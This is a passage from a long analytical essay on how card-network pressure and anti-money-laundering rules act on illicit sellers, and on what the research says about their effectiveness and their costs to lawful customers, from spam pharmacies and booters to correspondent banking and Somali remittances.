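In practice, the pressure came through the card networks. Brand owners, payment firms and the White House agreed on a quicker way to handle complaints about counterfeit goods. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks taking on new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital. That November a major software manufacturer began filing a series of complaints about sellers' accounts.

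*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured the results. Over about two years, the researchers tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 programs selling counterfeit software. They succeeded 429 times, and 30 banks handled the payments. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints, including the account each concerned and when the network received it. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

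A program could lose an account and still survive. Because programs often changed accounts even when nobody had complained, McCoy and colleagues divided the accounts that went out of use into those that had drawn a complaint and those that hadn't, then compared what they found at their next purchase. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Account that went out of use | Next payment went to the same bank | Next payment went to a different bank | No further successful purchase |
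|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

A complaint usually forced a pharmacy program to change banks, but it didn't make the program more likely to lose card payments altogether. The software programs seem to have done worse, although the 38 percent represents only six accounts.

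Better evidence about software comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 a program called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another bank. It had little reason to invent bad news for the people who brought it customers. A member of a Russian-language forum declared that the era of such software was ending, and wrote a week later that all the programs had closed, though at least two survived.

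Changing banks was also expensive. High-risk sellers often paid fees of 10 percent or more of each sale, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop. Their banks commonly held back another 10 percent for 90 to 180 days to cover later disputes and fines, and a seller that lost its account could lose this money. A program selling $2 million a month would have $1.2 million held back after six months. McCoy and colleagues say that sellers could lose more than $1 million in many cases, while the test purchase behind a complaint cost tens of dollars.

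The figures do not include total sales or the total amount of spam. Some frustrated buyers may have found another shop, and we can't tell from the figures how many gave up.

### How the sellers adapted

Sellers defended themselves by trying to stop investigators from completing a purchase. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned new customers to confirm their orders. Others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription, or blocked cards from banks that investigators had used. These checks also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through after his program started asking for photo identification.

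Many programs also began to lie about what they sold. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the pharmacy payments had an accurate category code. After Visa began to scrutinize those codes more closely, false ones such as "cosmetics" or "grocery store" became common, reaching almost 70 percent in the last two months of the study. One program that sold software ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain. False coding was risky, because many banks would close an account as soon as they heard of it, even if the person who complained didn't own a brand.

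Other programs took advantage of the rule that only the brand owner could complain, since only it could say with authority that a shop had no licence to sell its product. Two programs that sold software dropped the complaining manufacturer's products, went on selling other manufacturers', and kept their banks. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil, to avoid the trademark problem, though American buyers might not recognise the name.

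A few programs gave up on cards and tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. By all accounts this did not work for the software sellers. An earlier study found that one large online pharmacy received more than 95 percent of its revenue by card. Most buyers of cheap software in 2012 had no Bitcoin and little reason to get it.

The software campaign therefore had several advantages. Few banks would take these sellers, their customers wanted to pay by card, and the manufacturer could prove a violation with one purchase. The manufacturer was also willing to pursue every new account, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately.

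### Attack services and deepfakes

Some of these conditions also held for "booters", websites that will knock someone else's site offline for a few dollars a month. Most of them took payment through PayPal. *Stress Testing the Booters*, a study published in 2015, followed 23 of them while researchers reported their accounts to PayPal. The average life of an account fell from just over a week to about three and a half days. Booters were unable to take PayPal about 20 percent of the time before the reports began and 63 percent of the time afterwards. Seven of the 23 closed.

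Most of the others switched to payment methods such as Bitcoin, which suited their customers better than it suited people buying software or pills. The pressure also had to be constant, because a booter could open a new PayPal account within days. PayPal closed more booter accounts in 2017. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that revenue fell significantly and the sellers again turned to cryptocurrency. It also reports that the effects of past measures against booters, including arrests and seizures of web addresses, often faded quickly as customers went to other booters.

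In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms about people who sell sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the attorneys general asked the firms to cut off reported sellers and to look for others themselves. A victim can say she never consented, much as a software company can say it never granted a licence. But she may not know the images exist, and she can't be expected to make test purchases.

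Civitai, a large site where people share AI models that generate images, banned models of real people in spring 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and to new regulations. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site, Hugging Face. The models were free to download, so there was no payment to block.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied a more drastic event, the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites. It closed in May 2025 after an important service provider dropped it, a week after Congress passed a law against such images. On three other sites, deepfake activity stayed at or above the level they would have expected from the sites' other pornography. MrDeepfakes never identified the provider as a payment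 firm, and the new law arrived at almost the same time, so this isn't a test of card rules. The result does suggest that closing one site achieves little if its users can easily go elsewhere and many of them post without being paid.

### The ban on gambling payments

The United States tried something similar in 2006 with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payments for unlawful online bets and required regulators to make banks and card networks block them. The regulators declined to define "unlawful internet gambling" because the answer depended on a patchwork of federal and state laws, so banks had to block these payments without an official definition.

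Some companies left before any of those rules existed. Rose (2006), a law professor, reported that PartyPoker and the payment processor FirePay stopped handling American bets on 13 October 2006, the day President Bush signed the act. This surprised him because he thought the act added little to an operator's legal risk. One likely reason they left is that many of these companies had a lot to lose. Laffey (2008) recounts in *Risky business* that hostility from the Justice Department had kept the big American casinos out of online gambling and left the market to secretive offshore firms. Some of those firms later listed their shares in London, so they had directors whom prosecutors could name and shareholders who could sell.

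Private offshore companies had less to fear and took over the customers. Americans still lost almost $6 billion gambling online in 2008. Batt (2021) writes that offshore gambling continued largely without interruption until 15 April 2011.

On that day, which poker players call Black Friday, federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker with bank fraud, money laundering and illegal gambling, and seized their web addresses. According to the indictment, the companies had got round the banks' blocks by disguising payments as purchases of things like jewellery and golf balls from made-up online shops. When that became harder, they found struggling small banks that would knowingly process the payments. The big poker sites soon stopped serving Americans.

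In 2006, the payment ban drove out the companies that cared most about obeying the law, but removing those willing to lie took criminal charges in 2011. Even those charges relied partly on the ban, because it had pushed these companies into deceiving banks, which is a more serious crime than taking a bet.

Much of the gambling has since come back legally. Several states licensed online poker from 2013, and in 2018 the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting. Batt notes that DraftKings and FanDuel already had huge databases of fantasy sports players by then, and very quickly turned those players into sports bettors.

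Unlike the software campaign, the gambling ban had no aggrieved party. Gamblers who received their winnings had no complaint, and no brand owner was making test bets. Customers were also loyal enough to put up with awkward payment methods.

### Pressure on lawful sellers

Critics say that pressure through payment firms also harms lawful sellers. They mainly cite two episodes, one involving the government and the other mostly private companies.

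In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the Justice Department investigated banks and payment processors that took money from consumers' accounts for fraudulent businesses, mostly by direct debit rather than by card. In an early case, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million. Prosecutors said it had ignored obvious signs of fraud, such as the large share of debits that consumers' banks returned.

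The Justice Department said it was pursuing fraud. Payday lenders, gun dealers and Republicans in Congress believed it was trying to destroy lawful trades the Obama administration disliked. They pointed to a list of "high-risk" businesses published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator. The list put firearms dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew it in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

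The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even if prosecutors were interested only in fraud, a bank that sees a whole trade on a regulator's list and hears that prosecutors are sending out subpoenas may drop every business in that trade. A list of trades, unlike a high rate of returned payments, isn't evidence against a particular business, so a cautious bank can't use it to identify the honest ones.

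In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment firms to stop processing payments for game stores that sold games about rape and incest. Within two weeks Steam, the largest store for computer games, had removed some adult games and banned content that broke its payment firms' rules. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Developers objected that the changes affected lawful, non-violent games, and that nobody would tell them exactly which rule they had broken.

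Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any store to restrict one, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had spoken to the payment processors and their acquiring banks rather than to Valve. It said the processors had then cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand.

Both statements could be true. A network that acts through acquiring banks doesn't have to look at a game, and a bank that might be fined has reason to read a vague rule broadly, so no company in the chain had to take responsibility for the decision. Visa's rules also go further than many countries' laws. Visa forbids using its network to buy depictions of nonconsensual sex, including computer-generated ones, though a game about invented characters may be legal.

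This campaign shared much of what made the software campaign effective. Nearly all the customers paid through a few firms, and anyone could find the games by searching the store. But Collective Shout owned none of the games, and it objected to their content rather than reporting sales it could prove were illegal. The stores also had much more to lose than a spam pharmacy. If adult games brought in 2 percent of a store's revenue, keeping them would put the other 98 percent at risk, so the store would probably remove lawful games long before anyone fined its bank.

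## How much crime anti-money-laundering rules prevent

Anti-money-laundering rules are much harder to test than complaints to the card networks. Researchers could tell whether those complaints worked by trying to buy pirated software again a few weeks later. But an official who turns down a bribe because he couldn't bank the money leaves no record of the decision, and neither does a fraudster who picks another country.

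The amount of laundering is unknown too. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals worldwide made about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 percent of world output, with a range of 2.3 to 5.5 percent. FATF publishes no total because it thinks a definitive one is impossible, according to Napier AI, a company that sells compliance software.

Counting banks' suspicious activity reports doesn't measure how much crime the rules prevent. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) explains that if the number of reports doubles, there may be more laundering, banks may be catching more of it and scaring launderers away, or the amount of laundering may be the same and banks may have become better at spotting it. The Italian inspections described earlier made banks report more, but that doesn't show that the inspections prevented crime.

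People also disagree about what the rules are for. When Ferwerda's research team asked officials across the European Union, some said the aim was to reduce crime, others to confiscate criminals' assets, and others to comply with FATF. ANU Law's *International Law of Financial Crime* identifies a conflict between keeping criminals out of the financial system and watching what they do inside it. A bank that closes a drug dealer's account achieves the first aim, but the police may then be unable to see what he does with his money.

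### Seizure rates

Most overall estimates use a seizure rate, the money that authorities take from criminals divided by an estimate of what criminals made. *Ron Pol details his research revealing that anti-money laundering rules are almost completely ineffective* cites two official rates. In 2011 the UN drugs office put the worldwide rate at 0.2 percent, and in 2016 Europol, the EU's police agency, put the European rate at 1.1 percent. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the UN figure covers seized money, which authorities may later have to return, while Europol's covers confiscated money.

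These rates depend heavily on the estimate of criminal earnings. If the UN's 0.2 percent is based on its central estimate, the same seizures would be about 0.13 percent of its highest estimate and 0.31 percent of its lowest.

Ron Pol, a former lawyer who studies whether these rules achieve their purpose, used several countries' own data to calculate the share of criminal earnings they seized. His 2018 study, *Uncomfortable truths?*, treats this seizure rate as an interim stand-in for effectiveness. The rates ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. New Zealand had the highest, but its estimate of criminal earnings left out some important kinds of crime, so its true rate must be lower. Pol also calculated a rate of roughly 1.2 percent for the United States, which wasn't in the study. The country took about $4.5 billion in forfeitures in 2014, against estimated earnings of $364 billion from drugs and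 financial crime.

Pol's best-known result comes from *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), which concludes that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that complying with them costs over a hundred times what authorities recover. This is based on about $3 billion recovered each year, $3 trillion in criminal earnings and $300 billion in compliance costs, figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021).

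Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings can't be definitive. For example, by his own figures, American forfeitures in 2014 alone exceeded the $3 billion he gives for the whole world. Perhaps 2014 was unusual, or perhaps he counts only recoveries that the rules made possible. But even if the true total were five times as large, criminals would keep 99.5 percent of their money.

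### What a low rate leaves out

The rules could deter a lot of crime even if the police seize only a tiny share of what criminals earn. Suppose that criminals in each of two countries would earn $10 billion a year without the rules. In the first country, the rules deter nobody, and the police seize $10 million. In the second, the rules deter 30 percent of the crime, so criminals earn $7 billion, and the police seize $7 million of it. The police seize 0.1 percent of criminal earnings in both countries, but criminals in the second earn $3 billion less.

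The rate also does not count convictions. Bank records may help to convict a trafficker who has already spent everything he earned, without adding anything to the money seized. Pol accepts that the rules have a significant effect on the individual criminals they help to catch, but argues that all these cases together barely affect crime as a whole.

Some of Pol's critics reply that the rules are meant to stop laundering, not crime. He answers that such a large system would then have little point, because laundering matters mainly because it makes other crimes profitable. That seems right, but it doesn't address the more serious objection, which is about deterrence.

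The seizure rate can also overstate the rules' effect, because police would have found some of the money without a bank's help, for example when they arrested a drug dealer. Ferwerda noticed that in the countries with usable data, most laundering convictions were for laundering the proceeds of the offender's own crimes, and courts could often have confiscated that money for the original offence.

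Moneyness (2021), a blog about money, defends the rules on the grounds that without them, a banker who preferred not to know where deposits came from could serve criminals without knowingly breaking the law. On this view, a ban on laundering has little effect unless every bank has to meet a minimum standard of checking. This is a good argument for having some standard, but it gives much less support to the present one, which may cost far more than it needs to.

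### Unproven or ineffective?

The criminologist Michael Levi, who has studied these controls since their early days, is nearly as critical as Pol but makes a more limited claim. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, finds no basis for concluding that the rules have substantially reduced any type of crime, but he doesn't conclude that they have failed to. He thinks that abolishing laundering is too severe a test for the rules, and that a system strict enough to pass it would probably do intolerable damage to people who don't launder money.

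He also thinks that governments confuse activity with results. He quotes a British government factsheet about a taskforce through which banks and police share information. In about ten months, the taskforce contributed to more than 1,000 investigations by banks, the closure of more than 450 accounts and the freezing of £7 million. These figures don't measure whether people committed fewer crimes. The frozen money was also less than 0.01 percent of the laundering that affects the UK each year, which the same factsheet puts at probably more than £90 billion.

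FATF's evaluations have much the same weakness. Assessors look at numbers of reports, prosecutions and asset freezes, but Levi writes that they assume prevention instead of measuring it. A country can please them by charging more drug dealers with laundering their own earnings, which raises the number of laundering cases without necessarily catching more criminals.

In work that Pol quotes, Levi, Terence Halliday and the economist Peter Reuter call the system "highly cost-inefficient" and say it has produced no credible evidence that it works. Judge and Kashyap point out that American money transmitters get much weaker supervision than banks. Dirty money that disappears from the banks may therefore only have moved elsewhere.

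Ferwerda tried to compare the costs and benefits of anti-money-laundering rules directly. No EU member could supply all the statistics he needed, so he used the available data from the 27 members to model an imaginary country of 10 million people. He estimated that the rules would cost this country about €44 million a year, with half falling on banks and other firms covered by the rules and a third spent on supervising them. The rules would lead to only about €470,000 a year in extra confiscations.

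This ratio is close to Pol's, but Ferwerda draws a different conclusion from it. His table has no figures for most of the possible benefits, including fewer crimes and less laundering, or for the costs to privacy and to honest customers. The costs he does estimate are rough, and his estimate for supervision ranges from €0.3 million to €112 million.

By his numbers, the rules would need to prevent about €4.40 worth of harm per person each year to cover their measured costs. That doesn't seem impossible for laws aimed at fraud, drugs and corruption. Pol's $300 billion comes to nearly $40 for everyone in the world, which would be much harder to match. Nobody has shown that the rules meet either target. "Unproven" is therefore a fairer verdict than "almost completely ineffective", although the lack of proof after more than thirty years still reflects poorly on the rules.

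### The price of laundering

The rules might also reduce crime by making it less profitable. Levi discusses a handbook from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that values laundering services as the dirty money that goes in minus the clean money that comes out. A dealer who hands over $100,000 and gets back $90,000 has paid 10 percent.

As an invented example, suppose criminals launder $1 trillion a year and the rules raise the price of laundering from 5 to 10 percent of the sum laundered. Criminals would then pay an extra $50 billion a year, over sixteen times what Pol thinks authorities recover, and none of it would appear in the seizure rate. But most of that money would go to professional launderers, who are criminals too. The higher price might also deter a tax evader whose scheme was barely worthwhile, but it might have little effect on a cocaine importer with a huge profit margin.

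Levi distinguishes the price of laundering from its value to the offender, who pays to be able to spend the money openly and worry less about losing it. A fall in the price could mean that banks have become careless or that more launderers are competing for the work. Without consistent records of prices over many years, nobody can say how much the rules have raised them.

One discouraging example is TD Bank, where the largest laundering network bribed employees with gift cards worth roughly $1.20 for every $10,000 laundered. The network must have had other costs, and its clients presumably paid far more than that.

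Laundering controls could also change who commits crimes without reducing the total. Levi mentions that if large criminal fortunes became too hard to store, a larger number of small-scale criminals might commit the same amount of crime.

### Asking for an anonymous company

Experiments can't measure crime either, but they can test whether firms apply the rules. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman first tested firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account, so it can hide its owner unless somebody has checked who that is. FATF's standards require that authorities be able to trace the company to a real person.

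*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of the experiment. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,146 emails to nearly 3,800 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. They posed as consultants who wanted a company for ordinary reasons, such as limited liability and privacy, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need. They randomly varied the sender's nationality and added a sentence to some emails, so that some customers looked much riskier than others. In 2020 and 2021 they sent about 5,400 more emails to a larger group of firms.

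| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Willing, but wanted certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Willing, but wanted uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Willing without identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22 percent of the firms that replied wanted no identification, compared with about a quarter in the second. A customer would have needed to send about eleven emails on average to get such an offer in the first round and ten in the second. The two rounds covered different groups of firms, so the small increase may not reflect a real change. But countries had tightened their ownership laws over the decade, and the experiment found no sign of improvement. Refusals became more common and requests for documents less common, but offers that required no identification did not become rarer.

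Firms in rich countries offered anonymous companies more readily than firms in the offshore centres that rich countries often criticise. In the first round, it took more than 25 emails on average to get an anonymous company offshore, but only about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Over 40 percent of the American firms that answered asked for no identification. This fits the earlier complaint that FATF's lists mostly name small countries.

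*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that when sentences added to the emails made a customer seem corrupt, firms replied less often but were also less likely to ask for proper identification. An offer to pay extra made firms less careful, and mentioning international law had no significant effect. According to BYU News, firms became stricter only when an email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. Perhaps firms worry more about a particular agency that might take action against them than about rules in general.

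Laws seem to have some effect. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the first round with a database of financial secrecy laws and found that firms in countries with stricter laws were more likely to ask for identification. Strictness accounted for about 17 percent of the variation between countries, though some of that may reflect other differences, such as stricter countries having better-run firms.

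Public registers of company owners, a popular reform of the decade, wouldn't have improved the results much, because many of them require a declaration but no proof. The British register, for example, has included a false entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

### Asking for a bank account

Banks face far larger fines than the firms that sell shell companies, which might make them more careful. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) tested this with about 5,000 banks, including every bank headquarters on Swift's list. This time the researchers used real companies they had legally formed, because lying to a bank can be a crime. They emailed each bank about three times, months apart, and sent 15,563 emails in all.

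The researchers randomly varied where the company came from. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists the places, which included Australia and New Zealand as the low-risk comparison, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption risk, and Pakistan for terrorism risk. The researchers also randomly varied the company's stated turnover (more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million) and whether the email included extra sentences, such as one insisting that the owner's identity stay secret.

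Only 22.7 percent of the emails got a reply. About three quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless question the researchers sent beforehand. Most of the silent banks therefore probably don't answer such emails from anyone, and weren't using silence to turn away a risky customer.

The strongest warning signs, Pakistani companies and demands for secrecy, led to more refusals and fewer offers of an account. Otherwise, the differences were small. Companies from every other place got fewer replies than Australian and New Zealand ones, but among the banks that replied, the corruption risk did not significantly affect whether they refused the customer or asked for the owner's identification. Before the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected many more and much larger effects.

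Banks are supposed to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking risky customers more thoroughly. When they reacted to risk at all, they just refused those customers more often. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not make clear that the documents had to be the owner's. In *Banking bad?*, the published version of the study, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers.

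The size of the customer's business made no significant difference either. A bank that weighed the profit from an account against the chance of a fine, as in the refusal rule given earlier, should have been keener on the company with a turnover of $30 million. Findley and his co-authors suggest that large organisations follow scripts, which are fixed routines that employees apply to every case, such as sending the same standard reply to all foreign companies.

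A reply to a first email doesn't mean the bank will open an account. A bank may send everyone the same list of requirements and judge the risk only when the papers arrive. If so, the experiment would miss the most careful part of the process. The refusal rule may also be a better description of how managers decide which groups of customers to serve than of how a clerk handles an enquiry.

Evidence suggests that the later checks are often poor too. A British regulator found in 2011 that more than half of the banks it surveyed hadn't done the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks gave as their reason that these customers were "very nice". In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks.

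### Sanctioned names

The same researchers also tested sanctions screening, which ought to be easier than judging risk, in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2022). They sent about 5,000 emails to law firms and other businesses that set up companies. In half of the emails, they posed as Russian officials under sanctions to find out whether firms would turn them away. In the other half, they posed as ordinary customers in countries with little corruption.

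According to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023), Russian officials who had been on a sanctions list for years could get anonymous companies about as easily as anyone else in the study's first phase, which ended in 2020. They needed 14 emails on average to get one. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they needed about twice as many.

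Nielson concluded that "war, not law, proved important in sanctions enforcement". The law against dealing with these people was much older than the change in behaviour, which supports that conclusion. But governments also issued many new sanctions and threats after the invasion, so law may explain some of the effect. The test does show that firms can become stricter within months when they start paying attention. Even then, sending 28 emails costs almost nothing and is hardly a serious obstacle.

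### Deposits in Colombia

In 2008 Colombia introduced stricter rules for how its banks control money-laundering risk. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams compared bank deposits before and after the change in areas with a lot of drug trafficking and areas with little. Deposits fell in the high-trafficking areas and stopped moving in step with those elsewhere, which suggests that the rules affected drug money.

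This comparison is more informative than a seizure rate because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the new rules. It suggests the rules kept a good deal of money out of the banks. It doesn't show that traffickers sold less cocaine, and some of the missing deposits may have belonged to honest people who found the new checks too much trouble.

The change also hurt people who had nothing to do with drugs. Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas had less to lend, so they cut lending, including in places with little or no trafficking. Small firms that borrowed from these banks invested and sold less. A cost-benefit study that counted only the cost of compliance departments and the cash confiscated would miss both the fall in deposits and the harm to borrowers.

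### Better software

If banks mostly follow routines, better software might help by improving those routines. One promising method is network analysis, which maps who pays whom to find suspicious patterns across many accounts. It can detect more when banks pool their data, because each bank sees only part of the payment chain.

Project Aurora tested ways to detect money laundering, using artificial payment data that contained made-up laundering schemes. It was run by the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The project compared the usual method, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its own data, with machine learning and network analysis on data pooled between banks and across borders. The pooled methods found more of the schemes and raised fewer of the false alarms that take up much of analysts' time.

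The test was possible because the data were artificial, so the researchers knew exactly which payments were illicit. A real bank seldom learns whether a customer it reported was guilty, so it is hard to know from artificial data how well the software would work there. Software trained on past reports may only flag what analysts already tend to find suspicious. Launderers would also change their behaviour in response to the software. Pooling the data would expose many more lawful customers' payments to inspection.

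A more convincing trial would randomly assign accounts to the new software or the old system, then follow both groups for several years to see how many reports led to a conviction or a recovery. This would test the software on real criminals instead of artificial ones, though it would still measure detection rather than prevention.

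## Lawful customers refused and other costs of over-compliance

Nobody has shown how much crime anti-money-laundering rules prevent, so it is hard to say whether the benefits justify the expense and harm. Banks and other firms covered by the rules pay for staff, software and paperwork. Lawful customers suffer when a bank turns them away. The wider economy also loses if companies that can't send or receive money trade less and employ fewer people.

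Banks can often spend less on compliance by refusing more lawful customers. A bank with doubts about a customer can pay an analyst to investigate, or it can close the account at almost no cost. Lower compliance spending may therefore mean that the rules have become less demanding, or that banks are refusing more people.

### What firms spend

Many of the largest estimates of compliance spending come from companies that sell compliance software, which have an obvious interest in high estimates. For a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, collected cost data from 11 banks of different sizes. Their spending on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. This was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

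Eleven banks are too few to estimate a national total from, but the difference between small and large ones makes sense. A small bank needs a compliance officer and monitoring software even if it has few customers. It also has less money to check an unusual customer, such as a tile importer with one foreign supplier.

Estimates of compliance costs vary too widely for anyone to be confident of the total. In Ferwerda's model, banks and other firms covered by the rules pay about €2.20 per inhabitant a year, while Pol's worldwide figure is nearly $40.

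### Fewer correspondent banks

When a correspondent bank closes a foreign bank's account, thousands of customers can lose their payment route at once. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) uses Swift payment messages to count these relationships. For each corridor, or payment route from one country to another, it counts the "active correspondents", the banks that have sent or received messages along it.

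Active correspondent banking relationships fell by about 20 percent worldwide in the seven years to 2018, and active corridors by about 10 percent, according to *New correspondent banking data* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Relationships fell by 10 percent in North America and by 30 percent in the rest of the Americas. Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* reports that active correspondents have fallen by 22 percent since 2011. In 2019, 36 of the 50 territories with the largest losses were new to that group, and BIS notes that most were small island states and dependent territories with very poor scores for corruption.

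These counts don't measure lost payments, since fewer relationships were carrying more messages over the same period. Some countries had also moved payments to systems that don't use correspondent banks on Swift. Fear of fines wasn't the only reason banks left. A bank may close an account on a remote island just because the account loses money. But a bank that loses its only correspondent has a serious problem even if world traffic is growing, and its customers may have to use more expensive or unregulated channels.

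### Exporters in emerging Europe

The best evidence on what customers lose comes from four countries that relied heavily on correspondent banks: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) studies exporters there from 2011 to 2020 and treats BNP Paribas's penalty of almost $9 billion in June 2014 as the event that sped up correspondent banks' retreat. BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs, and the largest earlier penalty of this kind was HSBC's $1.9 billion. Other banks concluded that handling foreign banks' payments was riskier than they had thought.

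The researchers surveyed local banks to find out which had lost correspondent banks and when, then mapped the local banks' branches. They compared exporters in places where at least one branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in places where none had. Before the correspondents withdrew, exports in the two groups had followed similar trends.

Exporters in the affected places became less likely to keep exporting, and those that continued sold less abroad. Selling more at home made up only part of the loss, so their total revenue fell and, after a delay, they cut jobs. The pattern was the same when larger companies were linked directly to their main banks instead of by location. The losses were large and persistent, which suggests that the firms could not easily switch to another bank.

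This could happen to a company like the tile factory near Izmir. If the New York bank closed the Turkish bank's account, the factory could still make tiles, but Ana might buy from Spain rather than wait for it to find another way to be paid. Small and medium-sized companies suffered most, and some affected companies closed, according to a later version of the study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues.

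A lost correspondent bank is difficult to replace. In *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (2021), Borchert, de Haas and colleagues describe a survey of 93 local banks, which reported severe problems reaching the American financial system. New partners from Russia and Austria only partly filled the gap, and the Russian ones were almost certainly of little help after 2022.

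In a wider comparison of 17 countries, imports and exports both grew more slowly where more correspondent banks had left. Borchert and colleagues consider this less reliable than the company data because countries differ in many other ways. None of these comparisons separates illicit trade from lawful trade. Some of the lost exports may have been cover for money laundering, but it is hard to believe that most were, because the companies also lost workers.

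### Money for Somalia

Somali families are a clearer example of people harmed by banks they have never dealt with. A nurse in London who wants to help her mother in Hargeisa can give cash to a money-transfer company, whose agent in Somalia pays the mother. The company later settles with its agents through a bank. In the mid-2010s, aid groups including Oxfam estimated that Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in foreign aid.

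In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money transfer company, that it would close the company's account, along with those of many other transfer companies. Barclays was worried that some of them lacked adequate checks against money laundering and terrorist finance, but it had not accused Dahabshiil of a crime. The High Court in London ordered Barclays to keep the account open temporarily, and the two companies later settled.

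The same thing happened in the United States in February 2015, when Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of Somali transfer companies. The OCC had ordered the bank the year before to improve its controls, and the bank decided it couldn't meet the requirements for this business. The bank had handled an estimated 60 to 80 percent of transfers from the United States to Somalia. Oxfam put those transfers at about $215 million a year, so the closures disrupted routes that carried roughly $130 million to $170 million a year.

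Much of that money presumably still arrived through other companies or as cash in someone's luggage. The families faced higher costs, delays and a greater risk of theft, and the authorities lost records they would otherwise have had.

The banks had reason to worry. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled part of the country, and a bank in California could see only the transfer company's bulk payments, not the thousands of people behind them. Under the refusal rule, it makes sense for a bank to close an account that earns modest fees and carries even a tiny chance of a terrorism case. Neither bank had to weigh the mother's rent or school fees against that chance.

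### Trade that nobody had banned

Companies may also avoid lawful business because they expect it to become unlawful. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) studied this using customs records of Russia's imports and the dates when nine governments banned particular exports.

Suppose the United States bans exports of a certain pump to Russia in March 2022 and South Korea does not. Korean companies can still legally sell the pump to Russia, but they may well expect their own government to ban it too. Egorov and colleagues studied thousands of such products. They compared Korean pumps with other Korean goods in the same month, and with the same pumps from other countries, to remove changes that affected all Korean trade or all trade in pumps.

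For products first banned by any country in March 2022, shipments from sanctioning countries that had not banned them by the end of 2023 fell by an average of 34 percent from pre-war levels. Shipments from countries that banned the products later had already fallen by 45 percent before those bans took effect. For products first banned in April 2022, the fall in shipments from countries that had not banned them by the end of 2023 was significant for only about three months.

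The sanctions that governments added after April 2022, including the threat of more, reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half of imports at the 2021 rate. Two-thirds of the loss, roughly $24 billion, was in goods that the exporting country never banned. The threat had a smaller effect on each product than a ban did, but it covered far more trade. The total leaves out the direct effect of the sanctions imposed in March and April 2022, which were the large majority of the sanctions.

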